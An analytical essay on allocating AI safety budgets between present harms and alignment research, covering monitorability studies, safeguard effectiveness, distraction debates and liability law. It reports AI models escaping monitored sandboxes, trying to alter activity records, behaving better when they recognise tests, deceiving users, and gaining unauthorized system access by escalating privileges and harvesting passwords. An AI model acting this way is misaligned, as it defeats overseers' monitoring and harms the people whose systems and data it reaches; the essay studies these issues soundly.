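Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor may see only the agent's actions, or it may also read the agent's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well such monitoring could work on new models at AISI. It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

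One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex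 actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but has no figures on how often agents evade it in real use.

Agents have also broken rules outside such experiments. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, including one in the institute's own testing, as evidence that developers can't yet guarantee agents will behave as intended. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter records of their activity, though METR found no sign that the agents had successfully tampered with their written reasoning.

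These incidents show that the behaviour happens, but not how often. A developer could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of its agents' work, as long as the check caught most misbehaviour. In a hypothetical example, a monitor that detects 80 per cent of cases flags 40 in a million runs, which suggests that there were 50. If the monitor detects only 20 per cent of a newer model's misbehaviour, the same 40 flags suggest 200 cases. A developer that didn't measure the drop in detection would think misbehaviour had stayed the same when it had quadrupled.

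### How much harm does the spending prevent?

Developers have published some tests of how well safety work changes what models do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) used 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions, to test Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with weapons. OpenAI tested its October 2025 changes for people in crisis on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking instructions.

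| Safety work | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | 86% of jailbreaks succeeded | 4.4% | 95% |
| New training for self-harm conversations (OpenAI) | 23% of responses fell short | 9% | 61% |
| Training against covert actions (Schoen and colleagues) | 13% of test runs | 0.4% | 97% |

A developer can't use this table to divide its safety budget, because the table compares results from different tests. The alignment training and the weapons classifiers look equally effective, and both look better than the self-harm work, but a 61 per cent reduction in a common harm may prevent far more deaths than a 97 per cent reduction in covert actions that currently do little damage.

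Attackers also adapt to classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a demonstration version of its classifiers, and four people got through all eight levels within about a week. For self-harm, it is hard to know what a better response achieves. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of responses, and even a response they all approved of might not prevent a death.

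Another problem with alignment training is that models may behave well because they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues found that their training made o3 more likely to recognize a test, and that recognizing one reduced covert actions. Some of the 97 per cent reduction may therefore disappear in ordinary use. METR had a similar concern about the alignment tests in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The problem persists in newer models. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

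OpenAI estimated, using conversations that represent real use of ChatGPT, that o3 was deceptive in 4.8 per cent of its responses and GPT-5, a later model, in 2.1 per cent. This shows that developers can look for misbehaviour in ordinary use as well as in tests, although it isn't a direct check on the work by Schoen and colleagues, because the training and the behaviour were different. Developers can't do the same for systems that don't exist yet, which is where alignment research is supposed to prevent a catastrophe.

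The costs of safeguards are easier to measure than their benefits. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that added only about 1 per cent, in which a simple classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. For a developer that spends $2 billion a year on running its models (an invented figure), the cost would fall from $474 million to about $20 million. An old estimate could therefore overstate a safeguard's cost more than twentyfold.

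None of these tests measures harm prevented per dollar. A developer could estimate that for common present harms by introducing a safeguard in stages, but it would have to estimate the benefit of alignment research much more indirectly.

### What is it worth to learn more?

A developer that doesn't know how well alignment research works can pay to find out. The value of information is the gain the developer can expect from learning something before deciding. Suppose the developer in the running example has $20 million and must choose between alignment research and the first self-harm step, which prevents 1,600 DALYs. It thinks the research is equally likely to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 or by 1 in a million.

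| Effect of the research | DALYs prevented if the developer chooses now | DALYs prevented if it learns the effect first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 (research) | 4,000 (research) |
| 1 in a million | 400 (research) | 1,600 (self-harm safeguard) |
| Average | 2,200 | 2,800 |

If the developer has to choose now, it should fund the research, which would prevent an expected 2,200 DALYs, compared with 1,600 for the safeguard. If it could first learn how effective the research would be, it would choose the safeguard whenever the research turned out to be weak, and the expected number prevented would rise to 2,800. The information is therefore worth 600 DALYs. Preventing that many with the safeguard would cost $7.5 million, at $12,500 each.

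That is the most the developer should pay for a study that is certain to be right. A study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth much less. If it finds a weak effect, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the effect is strong, so the research would prevent an expected 0.2 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 400 = 1,120 DALYs. The developer would choose the safeguard instead and prevent 480 more. The study finds a weak effect half the time, so it is worth 240 DALYs on average, or $3 million.

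A study that is right no more than two-thirds of the time would not change this decision. Even if it found a weak effect, the research it evaluated would still prevent at least 1,600 expected DALYs, so the developer would have no reason to switch. Interesting findings can easily leave the decision unchanged, so before paying for a study, a developer should ask which result would make it move money.

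A larger budget also changes the value of perfect information. With $60 million, the developer would fund the research, the first self-harm step and the first medical-advice step. If it learned that the research was weak, it would instead fund the second medical-advice step, which prevents 640 DALYs, compared with 400 for the weak research. Switching would prevent 240 more DALYs half the time, so perfect information would be worth only 120 DALYs.

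If the developer left its $20 million unspent during a year-long study, it would miss the chance to prevent 1,600 DALYs with the safeguard that year, which outweighs the value of the information. It should therefore keep funding the best available option while the study runs, and reconsider when the results arrive. The results are more valuable if the developer can use them in several annual budgets, but less so if new models make them obsolete.

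A few million dollars could pay for several useful studies. Hong and colleagues' trial involved up to 23,868 hours of participants' time. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, participants' pay for a repeat would come to about $720,000, plus the cost of the laboratory and staff. A new trial could use current models and add a third group whose models have safety classifiers switched on, to measure both how much the models help and how much of that help the safeguards remove.

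To measure fraud, a developer could survey a random sample of the public instead of relying on complaints. It could also introduce a safeguard in some regions before others and work with banks to see whether losses fall or criminals switch to other tools. Both studies would improve the estimates for safeguards that compete with alignment research for money, though neither would show how well that research works.

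The most relevant study for alignment would test whether researchers can find and remove faults that somebody else has deliberately put into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it, and three did. A developer could repeat this with many models of increasing capability, using the alignment method under study on half of them without telling the teams which half. If the method stopped working as the models became more capable, the lower estimate of its effect would look more likely. The developer would still have to judge how closely the planted faults resembled accidental ones, and that judgement could determine whether the study's results would be correct often enough to make it worth funding.

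## Does work on one kind of harm help or hinder work on the other?

Most projects in the running example reduce only one kind of harm, so each dollar spent on alignment research leaves one less for safeguards. Real projects more often affect both, either by reducing both or by reducing one and making the other worse. Some critics also think that merely talking about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, hurts the people AI is harming now.

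### The distraction argument

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar objections from the media. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems, such as misinformation, biased output and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity and said that dwelling on the idea distracts from what matters now. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted to focus on current problems.

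These critics don't all have the same interests. Gebru distrusts warnings from people who profit from AI, but Clegg, who played the dangers down, also worked for a company that profits from it, so a critic's motives are weak evidence of whether the critic is right.

The argument most relevant to a budget is that work on possible catastrophes takes resources from work on present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, likewise describe the argument as a claim about limited talent, funding and attention. On this view, marginalized communities have to wait for justice until a speculative danger is dealt with.

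Swoboda and colleagues turned the complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

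They found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is now out of date, because the state passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, a year later. Still, California has now legislated on both subjects, which is poor evidence that one displaces the other.

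The second premise matters more to the argument, because all four effects could be real without taking anything away from work on present harms. Extra investment, for example, could fund both. The premise depends on the assumption that attention and resources are zero-sum, so that one cause can gain only what another loses. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but concede that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about current systems may want to clean biased and toxic text out of training data, while someone worried about extinction may expect that to achieve nothing. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

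### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether public concern about one kind of AI harm comes at the expense of concern about the other. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

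The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants still rated as more likely than a catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true drop of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

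The study is too limited to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", as a LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from it. Reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage, and people can stay just as worried about deepfakes while giving their votes or donations to another cause.

Events after the spring 2023 warnings about AI catastrophe give some evidence on whether such warnings draw votes and donations away from present harms. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Google searches for most prominent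 critics and organizations concerned with present harms held steady or rose. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order, the searches and the continued funding as signs that nobody was ignoring present harms. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, and foundations plan their grants months ahead. But a large and immediate loss of support for work on present harms would probably have been visible.

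Discussing present harms may even be the better way to get people interested in AI policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organizations, report that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Warnings of extinction, by contrast, have not produced lasting public pressure.

### Crowding out inside a company

People can become more worried about both kinds of harm at once, but when a developer's safety budget is fixed, any extra money for one must come from the other. The evidence about public opinion therefore doesn't show how the two kinds of work affect each other inside a developer.

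Whether fear of a catastrophe hinders work on present harms depends largely on whether it changes the total budget. Suppose a developer divides $60 million equally between safeguards against present harms and alignment research (all figures here are invented). If a frightening test result leads executives to raise the budget to $80 million and give alignment $45 million, the safeguards' share falls from 50 to 44 per cent, but they receive $5 million more. If the total stays at $60 million and alignment still gets $45 million, safeguards lose half their money. Even then, the shift would be a "distraction" only if the money had been doing more good in safeguards.

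Urgent product problems can also crowd out long-term research. A lawsuit, a news story or a release date sets a deadline for fixing a safeguard, while a study of how to control future systems can nearly always wait another month. Suppose 20 alignment researchers each work 48 weeks a year, and 12 emergencies a year each take five of them away for four weeks. The team would lose 240 of its 960 working weeks, or a quarter. If each person then needs two weeks to get back into the interrupted project, the loss rises to 37.5 per cent, though the company's accounts would still show 20 people working on alignment.

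Leike complained that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to products, but that doesn't show that work on present harms held back the Superalignment team. Building a product is different from protecting the people who use it. OpenAI has published nothing to show that it moved the team's chips to safeguards against fraud or self-harm, and those safeguards may have been losing resources to commercial work as well.

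### How much work serves both aims?

Researchers in the two areas rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the field most concerned with present harms, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other field. They found that 95.4 per cent did not seriously engage with it, 32 papers attacked it, and 59 tried to join the two fields' problems. The exact counts are uncertain because the model and the human checkers at first agreed only moderately, and the checkers changed some scores after reading the model's reasons. But most researchers clearly ignore the other field rather than fight it, so they could easily miss work that would help both fields.

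If the overlap were complete, alignment research wouldn't need its own money. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a similar argument, which holds that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as recklessness or malice. Because there are already good reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter. And if "human failings" includes every mistake anybody could make in building AI, the argument no longer helps decide where to spend.

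Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, accept that some projects, such as filtering training data and having outsiders test models, serve several aims. But they have found no good argument that this is usual. Even outside testing can miss the harm it was meant to find if nobody specifies that harm. An auditor asked to check a model's "alignment" might look for demographic bias when the client is worried about a model that copies itself to other computers.

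### Robustness to misuse

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving as intended when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that testers specify an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, then try to break the system as that attacker would. A model that recognizes disguised harmful requests is harder to use for fraud today, and the same ability would make a more capable model harder to use for a biological attack.

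Some alignment methods can make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people can't use a powerful system for a crime unless it does what they want. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more helpful, including to criminals, and its designers could use the same training to give it bad goals. Many safety researchers want systems that accept correction, but whoever controls such a system could "correct" it into helping with a coup. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable rather than change its goals, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct way for it to lead to catastrophic misuse.

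Much of this work should carry over to stronger systems, including the methods for finding weaknesses, the people who know how to use them, and training that keeps a model's goals stable in new situations. But today's defences may not carry over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. A filter that looks for suspicious requests may also miss an agent that does something dangerous without being asked. Robustness could even make things worse if the developer gave a system the wrong goals, because a perfectly robust system would be as hard for its developer to redirect as for an attacker.

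Few people have examined these questions from both sides. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified as bridging the two fields dealt with robustness to attack, compared with about 20 per cent of the papers that stayed within one field.

### Tools for detecting unwanted behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to learn what information a model's internal states contain. Developers can now use them to monitor misuse. Probes need little computation because they reuse calculations the model has already done, whereas other monitors send the whole text through a second language model. Researchers have also used probes to look for deceptive intent, so the same technique might catch both a criminal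 asking for malware and a model planning to mislead its developer.

A company that runs probes on its products gains software for reading activations and staff who know how to use it, both of which should be useful for later systems. The probes are less likely to carry over, because each is trained on a particular model's activations and needs labelled examples. Developers can collect many examples of people asking for help with hacking, but they have no examples of a much stronger system hiding a plan. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), even extending probes from hacking to biological weapons will require suitable training data, clear policies and separate tests.

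That work tested probes only on misuse by users, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a model that deliberately evades monitoring. The risk of missing such a model is greater if developers also use the probe's scores in training, because a model rewarded for low scores might learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect instead of learning to behave well.

A fix for a present problem can similarly make bad behaviour harder to detect. Jha and colleagues give the example of training a model so that its written reasoning doesn't offend users. The training may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. The product team would then see fewer embarrassing transcripts, but the alignment team would lose a warning sign.

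### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could themselves lead to a catastrophe. In this accumulative scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Most discussions of existential risk are instead about a decisive event, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys humanity or its prospects.

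Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made it hard to know what is true, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into essential systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

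One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that harm can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world recovered, and connections between countries helped vaccines spread. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor how harms interact, and acknowledges that measuring the risk is an unsolved problem. The argument gives a reason to study the accumulative route but doesn't show how likely it is.

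It also supports work on some present harms much more than others. The second self-harm step in the running example prevents 400 DALYs. For its effect on catastrophic risk to double that benefit, it would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that causes 400 million DALYs by 1 in a million. This is hard to believe, because suicides don't cause power grids or financial markets to fail. Preventing cyberattacks on essential services could more plausibly have such an effect.

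A developer can see only some of the relevant disruptions, because it has data on its own users but not on banks, elections or rival products. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find. A developer could support this network cheaply by reporting incidents to it.

### How to count work that serves both aims

Suppose a $20 million robustness project would prevent 480 DALYs of present harm and lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 in a million, which is worth another 320 expected DALYs. Its apparent cost-effectiveness depends on whether an evaluator counts the reduction in present harm, the reduction in catastrophic risk, or both.

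| How the developer counts the project (figures invented) | DALYs credited | Apparent cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | 480 | about $41,700 |
| Catastrophic risk only | 320 | $62,500 |
| Each benefit once | 800 | $25,000 |
| Two teams each claim both benefits | 1,600 | $12,500 |

With a budget of $60 million, and leaving alignment research aside, the developer funds safeguards that cost up to $31,250 per DALY. If the safeguards team and the alignment team each count only their own benefit, both will reject the project as too expensive. Its combined benefit is 800 DALYs prevented, so it should replace the second medical-advice step, which prevents 640 for the same money. But if each team counts the full 800 DALYs as its own, the project will look as cost-effective as the first self-harm step, and the developer may not cut it when it should.

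The same problem affects published spending. If both teams list the $20 million as their own, a $60 million safety budget looks like $80 million. The developer could avoid this by dividing the cost in proportion to the benefits, with $12 million from the safeguards team and $8 million from the alignment team. Each team would then pay $25,000 per DALY. This split is only a bookkeeping convention, and the decision to fund the project should depend on its total cost and benefit.

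Sometimes the developer can separate part of the cost. If a $14 million version of the project would prevent all 480 DALYs of present harm, the other $6 million buys only the reduction in catastrophic risk, at $18,750 per DALY. The developer should then judge the extra $6 million separately, whatever the merits of the basic version. It also has to avoid counting the same deaths in both benefits. An estimate of catastrophic risk that covers large cyberattacks, for example, may already include some of the harm that the safeguards team counts.

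Some safety work also makes models more capable, which can lead to dangerous systems sooner. Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, protects users from bad advice. But Jha and colleagues explain that people worried about an AI takeover may object to this work, because a model that understands its situation better could also be better at scheming against its overseers or hiding its abilities in tests.

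The developer should subtract any such increase in risk from the project's benefit. If the robustness project sped up capability research enough to raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 in a million, its benefit would fall from 800 DALYs to 680, and each would cost about $29,400. At 0.4 in a million, the project would be no better than the second medical-advice step. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but the developer can at least ask whether the work would noticeably shorten the time to its next model, and whether publishing it would help competitors do the same.

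## Which safety work would be paid for anyway?

A project can prevent a lot of harm and still be a poor use of money if somebody else would have paid for it. Suppose a developer's product teams would build a fraud filter anyway, because business customers insist on one. If the central safety team pays for the filter instead, its spending prevents no extra fraud. It in effect funds whatever the product teams do with the savings, which could even be work on a more powerful model.

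This matters most for the discretionary part of the safety budget, which managers can move freely because it isn't committed to meeting customer demands, court orders or legal requirements. A rough way to judge a use of this money is to multiply its benefit by the chance that nobody else would pay for it. The table does this for the running example, assuming that alignment research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 in a million.

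| Work costing $20m (all figures invented) | DALYs prevented | Chance that somebody else would pay | Extra DALYs prevented | Cost per extra DALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, first step | 1,600 | 80% | 320 | $62,500 |
| Self-harm, second step | 400 | 10% | 360 | about $55,600 |
| Medical advice, first step | 800 | 50% | 400 | $50,000 |
| Medical advice, second step | 640 | 20% | 512 | about $39,100 |
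| Alignment research | 640 | 10% | 576 | about $34,700 |

The first self-harm step falls from the top of the list to the bottom. The second step, which covers vaguer hints and less common languages, now ranks above it because fewer customers and journalists would demand that work. But this order depends on guesses. If the chance that somebody else would pay for the first step were below 64 per cent, it would again be the best use of the money.

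The safety team can reduce the guesswork by asking the product teams to commit the money. If they refuse, the safety team should pay. If it doesn't ask and wrongly assumes they will pay, 40 people a year will die.

### Customers, courts and the Federal Trade Commission

Customers pay for some protection. A bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks account details, and parents may cancel a subscription after a frightening news story. Lawsuits also push developers to add protections, as OpenAI's changes after the Raine case suggest.

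In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in September 2026, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC had begun the inquiry that summer, and in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

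The FTC's demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

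An inquiry like this gives a company a reason to spend on safeguards before the agency has reached any conclusion. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can impose an order that lasts 20 years and seek fines if the company breaks it. The pressure can also apply to work on catastrophic risks, because a security incident can be an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, which also worries people who fear loss of control. However, a company accused of deceiving customers about its safeguards can fix the problem either by improving them or by promising less.

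All these forces protect paying customers best. Someone who loses their savings to a scam that used a cloned voice has usually never dealt with the company that made the model, and may not know which company it was. A woman whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor. Present harms to people like these can be almost as neglected as catastrophic risk.

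### What the law requires against catastrophes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

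The developer then has to publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer that ranked fraud and self-harm above everything else would still have to do all this. But the law sets no minimum for spending or quality. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the law a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. Before passing it, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 11 minutes of sales at Anthropic's rate of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

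SB 53 also doesn't require alignment research. A company can comply by testing its models, restricting access to them and responding to incidents, so the law ensures funding for assessments but not for research on controlling stronger systems. It does make published commitments harder to abandon, because a company has to follow its own framework and justify any material change within 30 days, but this also gives a cautious legal department a reason to commit to very little.

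OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lawmakers had narrowed several categories of critical incident to events that cause harm, and most of them now require a death, an injury or a realized catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

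New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, which the American think tank AEI describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law, passed in 2026, is the first to require third-party safety auditors, according to a lawmakers' statement published by Capitol Releases. California is still working out how to apply its own law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists open questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. In early December, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

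The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers make their disclosures directly to regulators under the Act, whereas SB 53 relies more on publication. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the European Commission could begin in August 2026 to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

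Systemic risks under the Act include threats to public health and fundamental rights as well as loss of control, so a developer could spend money on compliance without spending more on preventing catastrophes.

### Damage larger than the company

If lawsuits made a developer pay for all the damage it caused, it would have a reason to buy every precaution that prevents more damage than it costs, even without a regulator. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

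Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident in the coming year, and a precaution would halve that chance. The table shows how much the precaution is worth to everyone together and to a company that considers only its liability.

| Damage from the accident (figures invented) | Most the company can pay | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company |
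|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion | $250 billion | $5 billion |

If the damage would be $5 trillion and the precaution costs $10 billion, society would gain two and a half times the cost, but the company would refuse to pay. Above $1 trillion in damage, a worse accident gives the company no more reason to prevent it, and after human extinction there would be no courts to hold it liable.

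Liability can also fail for small harms. A company worth $1 trillion could easily compensate victims for $100 million of fraud, but if the victims can prove their case for only 5 per cent of the losses, it pays $5 million. Its incentive to prevent the fraud is then 20 times too weak, compared with five times too weak for the $5 trillion accident. The insolvency argument therefore shows that the threat of lawsuits won't lead companies to fund enough work on catastrophes, but not that it leads them to fund enough work on other harms.

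### Insurance, regulation and personal motives

Compulsory insurance could in principle solve the problem. If the law made the developer insure the $4 trillion it couldn't pay itself, a fair premium would be 1 per cent of that, or $40 billion a year. An insurer that could verify that the precaution worked would halve the premium. The company would then save $20 billion on the premium and $5 billion in its own expected liability, so the precaution would be worth the full $25 billion to it.

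Probably no one would sell such a policy. Anthropic warned in its securities filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). American nuclear power companies have had to carry insurance for decades, but their pooled cover is roughly $16 billion per accident, or 0.4 per cent of the sum needed here. An insurer would also have to estimate the probability of a kind of accident that has never happened.

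The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. A company could still pay after a smaller accident, so the threat of damages would give it a reason to prevent the larger one too. The weakness is that a court would have to judge how close a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had come to something much worse.

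Regulation can require precautions before anybody is hurt, so it doesn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards. SB 53 does this only weakly, because a $1 million penalty won't persuade a company to buy a $10 billion precaution, although publicity about breaking its own framework might cost the company far more.

The people who run a company may care about more than its liability. They and their families would die if humanity went extinct, and many of them joined the field because they were worried about that. Nolan reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic's founders can act on such beliefs more freely than most executives, because a special class of shares lets them largely control the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz.

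But Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. If so, the founders' concern may lead Anthropic to fund a lot of alignment research and monitoring, but not to accept long delays. A founder who believes that a rival would be more dangerous can decide against a delay, just as one who wants the profit can.

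### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's securities filing describes many of these pressures. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company's success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and it admits that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more passwords and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

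The risk section has 69,800 words, about 30 per cent of the filing. Its length is limited evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might sue over an undisclosed one. A long warning about extinction doesn't commit the company to spending anything on research.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how the company's products could harm everyone else. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to publish a second statement covering those wider harms. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures describe effort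 rather than results.

A filing has to cover risks to investors, so blaming it for leaving out risks to other people is a little unfair. The omission still shows which harms investors have a financial reason to press a company to prevent. They would want a fraud safeguard if fraud would lead to lawsuits or lost sales, but not if the victims can't trace the harm to the company.

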